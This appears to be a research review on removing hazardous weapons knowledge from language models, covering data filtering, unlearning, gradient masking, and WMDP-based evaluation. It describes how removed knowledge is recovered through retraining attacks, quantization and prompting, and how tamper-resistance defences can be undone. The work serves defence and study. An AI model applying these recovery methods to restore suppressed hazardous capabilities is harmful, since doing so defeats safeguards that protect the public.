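In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without that information. This cut the models' margin over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, leaving two thirds of it, and preserved useful abilities. The effect was smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different models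 and tests, so the figures don't show which filter was better.

Many developers say they filter the training data for their released models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google among them, citing documents that include the model card for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and the technical report on Google's Gemma 3. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) looked at similar statements and found that none explained precisely what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how complete any developer's filtering was.

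Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data of Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Biological databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so the developers of these models could look up what to remove, but web text has no such labels.

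### What a filter misses

Suppose a training set contains 1,000,000 passages relevant to a weapon and a filter finds 99% of them. The other 10,000 stay in, and what a model learns from them depends on how many of them support each fact.

| Share of passages found | Left out of 1,000,000 | Left for a fact in 20,000 passages | Left for a fact in 1,000 passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 20,000 | 400 | 20 |
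| 99% | 10,000 | 200 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 2 | 0 or 1 |

In the experiments described earlier, a model given ordinary training learned nearly all the facts supported by about 200 records but few of those supported by only one. Sometimes 10 to 15 exposures were enough to learn a fact.

On these figures, a filter that catches 99% of relevant passages would probably fail to remove the fact that appears in 20,000 passages, and the fact that appears in 1,000 would be borderline. A detail that appears in 50 would usually disappear completely or survive in just one passage. Filtering is therefore most reliable for rare details, which may be good enough if the basic science of a weapon is widely known and the obstacle to building one is specialist know-how.

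These figures come from small models or from short training runs on a few hundred thousand documents. In a frontier model's training data, ten stray passages would be scattered among trillions of other tokens, which might make them harder to learn from, but larger models usually learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again at some size, once models can learn a dangerous capability from the few samples the filter misses.

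Shilov and colleagues point to research by Souly and colleagues on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of examples needed stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of ordinary facts, filters will have to keep improving, because a training set ten times as large, filtered equally well, would contain 100,000 missed passages instead of 10,000. But attackers design poisoned examples to have a strong effect, so this finding is weak evidence about stray paragraphs in ordinary documents.

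The results of *Deep Ignorance* suggest that this arithmetic is too pessimistic. On a labelled test set, the term list found 98% of the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the classifier, which flagged 0.94% of the 410 million documents in the first stage, or about 3.9 million. If 3.9 million documents were relevant, a filter that finds 98% of them would have missed about 80,000. Yet the model trained on the filtered data did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden.

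The most likely explanation is that the missed documents were not a random sample. A document with fewer than two of the 6,178 technical terms probably contains little specialist detail. But a detailed document could also lack those terms if it were in another language or deliberately disguised its wording, and the web pages in this experiment were all in English.

Random errors do much more damage. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text, up to half of all tokens in one experiment, but the models then became worse at other subjects too.

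Relevant text can also be hidden in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in a few of its English training documents. Removing single tokens handles such cases better than removing whole documents, but it requires a classifier that takes each word's context into account. They trained theirs on labels from models much more capable than the ones whose training data they were filtering. A developer building the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to produce the labels.

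### Where the subject ends

Specialists may disagree about which documents belong to a hazardous subject, and therefore about which ones a filter has missed. A random sample of terms from the *Deep Ignorance* list includes "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine". Many documents with two such terms must be about public health. In the test set, only 44% of the documents that the list flagged were relevant. In the first stage of training, the list removed about 35 million documents, nine times as many as the strict classifier would have.

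General tests like those in the table can't show whether the larger figure was a mistake, because they contain few questions a vaccine researcher would ask. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

O'Brien and colleagues also say they do not try to settle where acceptable knowledge ends, and instead adopt WMDP's boundary. This makes their result look stronger than it is. The makers of WMDP wrote test questions from some of the papers in their hazardous collection, and O'Brien and colleagues built the term list from the same collection. The test therefore measures how well the filter removed the subject as those papers define it. A weapons expert with a different definition might find more left in the model.

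Protein models avoid most of this dispute, since a sequence either comes from a virus or does not. The widest filter that Maiwald and colleagues tried also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. Yet in the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data clearly worsened predictions about mutations in only one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the average correlation between predictions and laboratory results fell by just 0.018 across nine datasets. Filtering generally affected language modelling most where the unfiltered model had been best, so there may have been little knowledge of some families to remove.

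Even a complete list of documents about a hazardous subject may leave out other documents from which a model could learn it. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge. They add that removing one chemical synthesis could lead the model to suggest another route to a harmful substance.

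### Finding a document too late

Searching the data takes much less computing power than training. The most compute-intensive filter in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% as much as training one model. But if the developer finds more hazardous documents after training, the only way to leave them out completely is to retrain from scratch. Training one 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 15,600 hours of computing on H100 chips, which would cost about $62,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Retraining a frontier model would cost far more, and a developer might have to pay for it each time someone finds another group of documents.

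Disputes about the boundary add to the cost of filtering. If virologists, security researchers and the public each need a model with different knowledge, filtering requires a separate training run for each version. Roland and colleagues calculate that producing five versions this way costs five times as much as training one model.

Adding knowledge to a model later is easier than removing it. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could build a filtered model for the public and then train a copy on the missing material for trusted users. This gives developers a reason to remove too much at first, because if they later decide that a document was harmless, they can train the model on it without starting again.

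### Unlearning from an incomplete list

Unlearning could avoid the cost of retraining, but it also starts from a list of documents. Triantafillou and colleagues describe 2024 experiments in which Goel and colleagues tried to remove the effects of corrupted training data, giving the unlearning methods either all the corrupted examples or only some of them. Methods designed for complete lists failed catastrophically when the list was incomplete.

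Certified unlearning can't avoid this failure because, as in the example of 50 documents out of 5,000, a model retrained without the listed examples can still learn the corruption from the unlisted ones.

To do better, a method has to generalise from the examples on the list to the ones nobody found. Schoepf and colleagues tried this in 2025 by moving the effects of the corruption into new neurons, which they could then remove. Shilov and colleagues report that the method still worked when only half of the corrupted examples were on the list. The experiments were also an early look at how success depends on how regular the corruption is. When an attacker adds the same mark to every corrupted image, the pattern is about as regular as it can be. Documents that help someone make a weapon have much less in common, so they are probably harder to generalise from.

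Unlearning sometimes generalises further than intended. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a model that was told to forget the steps for theft and may also have forgotten the steps for making a bomb. They interpret this as losing the ability to respond harmfully, which doesn't show that the model lost its knowledge of the chemistry. They leave open how much of the training data on a subject a method needs, and when a developer should look for more documents instead of relying on the method to generalise.

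### Confining a subject to removable parameters

A more promising way to tolerate missed documents is to prepare for removal during training. Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, the technique used for the Wikipedia models in the earlier experiment on entanglement. It has five steps:

1. Reserve a small part of the network for the hazardous subject.
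2. When training on text labelled hazardous, change only the reserved weights.
3. When training on text that is confidently labelled harmless, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest learns to work without it.
4. Train normally on all other text.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

The method can work even when some documents are missed, because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved part specialises in the subject, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too, even though training doesn't restrict the changes to it.

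Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the other weights by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing their knowledge of Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100%, because the model would train on all of it. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, and in the largest model it stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

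If leakage were 1% for a hazardous subject, a model would learn about as much from 200 missed passages as it normally would from two. A filter that catches 99% of the passages would then be adequate for far more facts. But Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than weapons research is from ordinary biology.

A harder test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Masking removed more knowledge of biology than leaving out all articles labelled as biology. It also removed more than a stricter filter that left out medicine, chemistry and the environment as well, and it kept some of the knowledge of those subjects that the stricter filter lost. Masking needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

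Roland and colleagues gave each of four subjects its own removable module in models with 800 million parameters. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They left half of the training data unlabelled. With the modules removed, the model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. When they used filtering instead, the figure was 85%. Even perfect filtering would not bring the figure to zero, because general text also helps a model to predict specialist text. A model at 60% still has a lot of ability in these subjects, and it is unclear how much of that ability would help someone do harm.

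Neither method has a guarantee like that of certified unlearning. Setting weights to zero removes whatever only those weights contained, but nothing limits what the other weights have learned. In the 800-million-parameter models, text labelled hazardous also changes the shared weights about half of the time, because this improves performance when the modules are switched on.

Selective gradient masking is stricter, but the two parts of the network still work together on unlabelled text, so what the reserved part has learned affects how the rest trains. The final weights therefore differ from those of a model trained without the labelled text. Neither paper proves an (ε, δ) bound on the difference, so developers must rely on measuring leakage instead. They can do this for Spanish because they know which stories are in Spanish, but for a weapon they would first have to find the documents they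 had missed.

### What would settle the question

The most useful result still missing is how many passages must survive filtering for a model to learn a fact, and how that number changes as models grow. Researchers could measure this by planting thousands of invented facts in ordinary documents, some in ten passages and others in tens of thousands, and running a realistic filter over the data. They could then train models of several sizes on what remained and test each fact separately. They should use the filter's actual errors instead of simulating them at random, because random errors would miss the most informative passages as often as the least informative, and a real filter might not.

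If even large models needed hundreds of surviving passages to learn a fact, a filter that caught 99% of the passages would keep them from learning all but the most widely described facts. A model trained on the filtered data would then be a practical reference for subject removal. If a handful of passages were enough, developers would need either a nearly perfect search or a method that confines what the search misses.

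Anyone trying to find all the passages would also have to estimate how many a real search has missed. One way is to compare two searches that work differently. Suppose the first finds 900,000 passages and the second 800,000, with 720,000 in common. Together they have found 980,000 different passages. If their mistakes are independent, the estimated total is 900,000 × 800,000 ÷ 720,000, or 1,000,000, so 20,000 were missed by both. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of passage, such as those in rarer languages, the true total is higher.

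## Does removed knowledge come back?

A model may still help someone build a weapon even after its developer finds every document on a hazardous subject and removes what the model learned from them. The knowledge may still be in the weights if the removal only trained the model not to use it. The model may infer it from science that the developer left in. Or a prompt or search may supply it while the model is running.

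Some researchers therefore want a different guarantee. It would specify what resources an attacker would need to recover the knowledge and how much the finished system would help them, regardless of its training data.

### The standard test

Most of the evidence comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) because AI companies kept their own tests of dangerous knowledge private. Academics and consultants wrote its four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. Because a public test can't contain instructions for a weapon, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, borders on it or is one component of it.

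They also withheld 122 biology questions that seemed too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

The original paper describes 4,157 questions. The version now in use has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) divides into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

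The first unlearning results looked very good. Li and colleagues used CUT, an early form of RMU, on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The model's biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its general knowledge score on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They also tried an automated attack on a larger model, Yi-34B. The attack got the original model to answer within 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

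Li and colleagues thought a model with a low score probably lacked the knowledge an attacker would need. They didn't think a high score made a model dangerous, because the model might be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

Many current models score high on the test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives four open-weight models biology scores between 78.1% and 86.4%, so the test no longer separates them well. O'Brien and colleagues found that models could answer 405 of the biology questions, nearly a third of the total, from the options alone. A model that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score about 49% with little knowledge of the subject.

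Researchers still usually test unlearning with WMDP, often on old, small models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which came out in November, uses it on Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B.

### Hidden or removed

A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is gone or that it remains in the model but no longer appears in its answers. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a way to tell which.

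They begin with a definition. Take a question whose answer is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer if the resulting weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the other year been correct. With Y for the answer and U(θ) for the unlearned weights, this means

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

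where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. Pufferfish privacy makes the same kind of comparison between possible worlds, and this condition corresponds to allowing no leakage at all.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. If the model can then answer the held-out questions, the answers must already have been in its weights, because the retraining can't have taught them.

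They used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, and built four collections:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- questions from MMLU, grouped so that the subjects had little in common
- WMDP questions, without those that overlapped or tested skills
- the birth years of invented people

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama 3 8B, at strengths that reduced its accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. They calculated a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For the three collections of real facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

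Because models get some answers right by guessing, this figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survives unlearning. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would still have kept 80% of the original's margin over guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when Deeb and Roger used RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, retraining recovered most of the years.

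The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning just before the unlearning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so these two methods had removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of the birthdays.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) offers an explanation. If a model learned some facts in a final round of training, reversing that round restores an earlier model without those facts and preserves everything else the earlier model had learned. No such earlier model exists for facts from the original training, and the paper proves, under certain assumptions, that removing them must also remove some other knowledge. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which train a model on invented facts and then remove them, may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

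A model that passes the relearning test may still contain the knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a hard case for the test by storing birthdays in one half of the layers and unlearning them in the other half. Accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test also requires separate facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming.

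In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), retraining an unlearned model on a few biology samples also restored its knowledge of cybersecurity, and retraining on cybersecurity samples also restored its knowledge of biology. Since biology samples don't teach cybersecurity, this is hard to explain unless the knowledge was only hidden. Retraining on unrelated text recovered nothing in this study, although Barez and colleagues cite other studies in which a small amount of harmless, unrelated text was enough to restore knowledge.

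A certificate of unlearning would rule out this kind of recovery, because the unlearned model and the retraining reference would stay (ε, δ)-indistinguishable after any further training that doesn't use the deleted documents. The methods in these experiments have no such certificate.

### Recovery by accident

Knowledge can return without an attacker. Companies usually compress a model before running it, often by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that this can partly reverse unlearning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps between the rounded values are about 0.00084 or wider, while unlearning may change a typical weight by only a few millionths. Most weights therefore round to the same value as they would have without unlearning.

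In the paper's experiments, models that had forgotten a substantial amount regained at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy after compression. The paper also cites an earlier study in which up to 83% of forgotten knowledge returned. Methods whose effects survived compression had mostly done very little, lowering scores on the unwanted subject by an average of 1.6 points.

Sadhu and colleagues designed a method that makes larger changes to fewer weights. After compression, the treated model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell by another 4 points.

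Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that unlearned models regained some knowledge when trained on general instructions unrelated to the forgotten subject. An extra training stage reduced this recovery. A company that adapts an unlearned model for customer service could therefore restore some of the removed knowledge without realizing it.

### Resistance as a training budget

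If retraining can usually recover knowledge, a developer could try to guarantee that it is expensive. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) writes this down as two conditions. The first limits the damage to abilities the developer wants to keep. The second is

M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ for every attack a in A(B) and every format f in F

θ stands for the released weights, and A(B) contains every attack that costs no more than the budget B. "Cast" converts the weights to the precision at which the model will run, so the guarantee also covers compression. M_f is the model's score on questions about the unwanted subject in format f, and τ is the highest score allowed. With B = $10,000 and τ = 30%, for example, the guarantee would mean that no attack costing $10,000 or less could get a score above 30%, whatever the question format.

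Unlike a certificate of unlearning, this guarantee sets no minimum on what the model must know and doesn't depend on which documents taught the subject. But it must hold against every attack, and researchers can test only the attacks they think of. Testing can therefore disprove the guarantee with one successful attack but can't prove it, however many attacks fail.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a few tests can be. For several training settings, they counted the steps needed to raise a model's score on WMDP's biology questions above 60%. The table gives the slowest and fastest results for each model. TAR is a method designed to resist retraining, and the filtered model is one that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

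| Model | Score before retraining | Slowest setting | Fastest setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 48.2% | 93 steps | 10 steps |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 23 steps |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66 steps |
| Filtered model | 40.8% | 47.6% after 510 steps | 126 steps |

At the fastest setting, TAR delays an attacker by 56 steps compared with no protection. Someone who tested it only at the slowest setting would conclude that it works almost perfectly.

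The filtered model lasted longest, but it reached the 60% target score after 126 training steps, far fewer than the 10,000 it withstood in the original *Deep Ignorance* experiments. The target score explains part of the difference. Even the unfiltered model in that study answered only about half of the biology questions correctly, so the filtered model could not reach 60% just by recovering what filtering had removed. It also had to learn new answers or get better at the test. Step counts are therefore hard to interpret without the training material, settings and target score.

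Comparisons within one experiment are more informative than comparisons across experiments. In the largest models that Rathi and Radford tested, undoing RMU took one thirteenth as much training text as undoing the filtering of medical tokens from the training data, and two thirds as much as undoing the filtering of whole documents. RMU also weakened faster than filtering as models grew. Shilov and colleagues found that selective gradient masking, which confines knowledge of a subject to weights that can be removed, took as many training steps to undo as strict filtering.

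Most newer unlearning methods improve on older ones but still fall far short of this. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), retraining on 60 samples brought the biology score of a model unlearned with a common method back to 63%, compared with 36% with the paper's own method. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a score of 58.4% after 100 steps as "substantially suppressed". That is lower than the 64.5% for an older method, but still more than twice the score expected from guessing.

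A model can also resist retraining because unlearning has damaged its general abilities. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points on WMDP. Three others regained about one point or less, but unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities. Another three regained almost nothing because unlearning had removed very little knowledge in the first place.

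*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes a more promising approach by training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that the unlearned model retains but doesn't show in its outputs mostly isn't passed on. Training a fresh model this way takes a lot of computation, so the paper also tests starting from a partly scrambled copy of the unlearned model. More scrambling made the knowledge harder to relearn but required more computation. A developer could therefore choose how much computation to use for more resistance to relearning, up to roughly the resistance that filtering the data and retraining would provide.

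### Limits on the cost of recovery

Rosati and colleagues also tried to make retraining difficult without removing anything. Their method rescales parts of the network so that its answers stay the same but ordinary training breaks the network. At high enough strength, the defence defeated every standard training method they tried. But they also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. The work this takes grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength, so squaring the strength from 10,000 to 100 million doubles the attacker's work. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down.

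Removing all the information a model could reveal doesn't guarantee slow retraining either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a small classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. One layer was set to zero, so the classifier's internal signal was the same for every story and carried no information about its topic. The weights of the preceding layer were then multiplied by one of 14 factors between 0 and 1.

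All 14 versions gave identical outputs but responded differently when the blank layer was retrained. Halving the factor had the same effect as making every training step a quarter as large, and at a factor of zero the blank layer could not learn.

This classifier still contained information by Deeb and Roger's definition, because its other layers were trained on the same task. But a model that never learned a subject can also be cheap to teach if it knows the surrounding science. For example, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that undoing filtering in a protein model would cost less than $100.

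At most, removal forces an attacker to spend as much effort as it would take to teach the subject to an equally capable model that lacks it. If another open-weight model already has the knowledge, the attacker can use that model without retraining it.

### Knowledge inferred from other science

Suppose a developer removes a fact C perfectly but leaves two harmless facts, A and B, which together imply it. A model that can reason may work out C whenever someone asks. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove A or B, weaken the model's reasoning, or block this inference. Removing A or B hurts legitimate users, and weaker reasoning would make the model much less useful. Blocking one inference is difficult because the same reasoning applies to many other facts.

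A model may infer removed knowledge from clues spread across several documents. If one document gives the distance from an unnamed city to Madrid, and two others give its distances to Berlin and Rome, the model may identify the city as Paris. A filter that checks documents one at a time would remove none of them, because none names the city.

Barez and colleagues describe knowledge as fairly local, such as a fact, and a capability as what emerges when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. They think unlearning works best for deleting personal data, because the examples to remove can be identified. It gets progressively harder for knowledge spread over many documents, for dual-use knowledge whose danger depends on who is asking, and for capabilities that don't come from any particular documents. In one of their examples, a model reconstructs a method for attacking computer systems from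 basic programming concepts.

The threat from inference depends on how well models do research. The best current models make original discoveries, especially in mathematics and computing, so it would be unwise to assume that a model can't combine two published facts. A model can often check its own reasoning in those fields, but only an experiment can show whether a plausible idea about a temperature or a growth medium is right. Inference is therefore a serious threat to the removal of anything that follows from published theory, and a smaller one for practical details that people found by trial and error. The threat will grow as more AI systems get access to laboratory equipment or to people who can run experiments for them.

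### Knowledge supplied from outside

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that a model can learn from its prompt. They imagine a developer who wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes "tiger" perfectly but has to keep "cat", "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for other animals. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again.

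Shumailov and colleagues make the same argument about bombs. A model that had never seen the word "bomb" could still design one if it knew enough chemistry and the user described what the bomb should do. This applies even to a model trained from scratch without the subject, so no unlearning method can prevent it. They conclude that developers will also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

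In the simplest case, a user pastes a dangerous protocol into the prompt. The user already has the protocol, so the model adds only explanation and troubleshooting, but that help could still be important because following a protocol is often harder than finding one. If the model has a search tool, the user doesn't need to have the document. Much of what a model learned in training came from pages a search engine can also reach, so removing that knowledge from the weights may only mean the model has to look it up.

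The table compares how the guarantees discussed so far deal with the three routes.

| Guarantee | Knowledge hidden in the weights | Knowledge inferred from other science | Knowledge supplied from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differential privacy | Limited for details in one or a few sequences | Not limited | Not limited |
| Certified unlearning of listed documents | Limited for what only those documents taught | Not limited, and the model must keep it | Not limited |
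| Match to a model trained without the full subject set | Limited if the set is complete | Not limited, and the model must keep it | Not limited |
| Distributional unlearning | Limited on average, if the developer retrains | Limited on average at best | Not limited |
| Pufferfish privacy for a named secret | Limited | Limited only if the imagined worlds differ in that science too | Not limited |
| Maximum score within a training budget | Limited up to the budget | Limited if the questions test for it | Limited if the attacks include documents and tools |
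| Maximum help from the deployed system | Limited unless someone changes the weights | Limited | Limited for the tools covered |

The last two guarantees can cover the most, but in practice they rest on tests and not on proofs.

### What developers have to show

AI companies' safety frameworks set out when a model is too dangerous to release, usually based on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the risk from biological weapons as limited because the model's "marginal contribution" is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". The evidence comes from tests of the model's knowledge, its work as an agent, its refusals and how much it helps people.

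That list does not include proof that the knowledge is absent from the weights. Under the framework's standard, removal counts only if it changes the test results. A certificate of unlearning wouldn't meet that standard, because a model can exactly match one retrained without the data and still be very helpful to an attacker.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* similarly reports that its model scored no higher than open-weight models of similar capability on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP.

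The comparison with other models is sensible for a single release, because withholding what everyone can already download protects nobody. It works less well over time. If each developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the baseline can rise a long way without any single release adding much. The comparison also gives developers little reason to remove knowledge that other open-weight models already have, although the baseline can't fall unless some developer removes it first.

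### The case for removing knowledge anyway

Filters, monitoring and limits on search tools don't stay with a model after someone downloads it. The only defence left is whatever the developer has done to the weights. Making removed knowledge even modestly harder to recover may stop people without the skill or patience to retrain a model. Rosati and colleagues distinguish this kind of safety, which prevents accidents and casual misuse, from security against a determined attacker, which their theorem shows is much harder to achieve.

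Removal can also be useful for models that stay on a company's servers. Li and colleagues presented unlearning as part of a larger defence in which the public would use an unlearned model and approved researchers would use the original. If a member of the public got past the refusals and filters, they would find less hazardous knowledge to extract. As a rough illustration, if 5% of harmful requests got past the filters and the unlearned model answered one in five of those correctly, 1% of harmful requests would succeed.

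That calculation assumes that the two defences fail independently, which may not be true. Barez and colleagues warn that removing knowledge can create blind spots in a model's other safeguards. A model without information on how a toxin is made may fail to detect when a series of innocent-looking questions amounts to asking how to make one. A separate filter that keeps the knowledge could avoid this problem, but it would have to stay on the company's servers.

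### An experiment with real tasks

Researchers could compare the two views by measuring what people can do with a model, using a harmless subject that is as obscure and practical as the dangerous one. They would need three versions of the same capable model: one trained on everything, one trained without the subject, and one trained on everything and then made to unlearn the subject. Beginners would use these versions to attempt a real task, such as growing a difficult crystal. Some would have only the model, some would also have a search tool, and some would have both, plus money to retrain the model. A control group would have the search tool and an ordinary model from another developer.

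If people using the filtered model did no better than the control group even with a search tool and a retraining budget, removal would give lasting protection. If they caught up with users of the full model as soon as they could search, the developer should focus on controlling tools and filtering answers. If they caught up only after spending a certain amount on retraining, a guarantee should state that amount, and the developer would have to remeasure it as attacks improved and other open-weight models became more capable.
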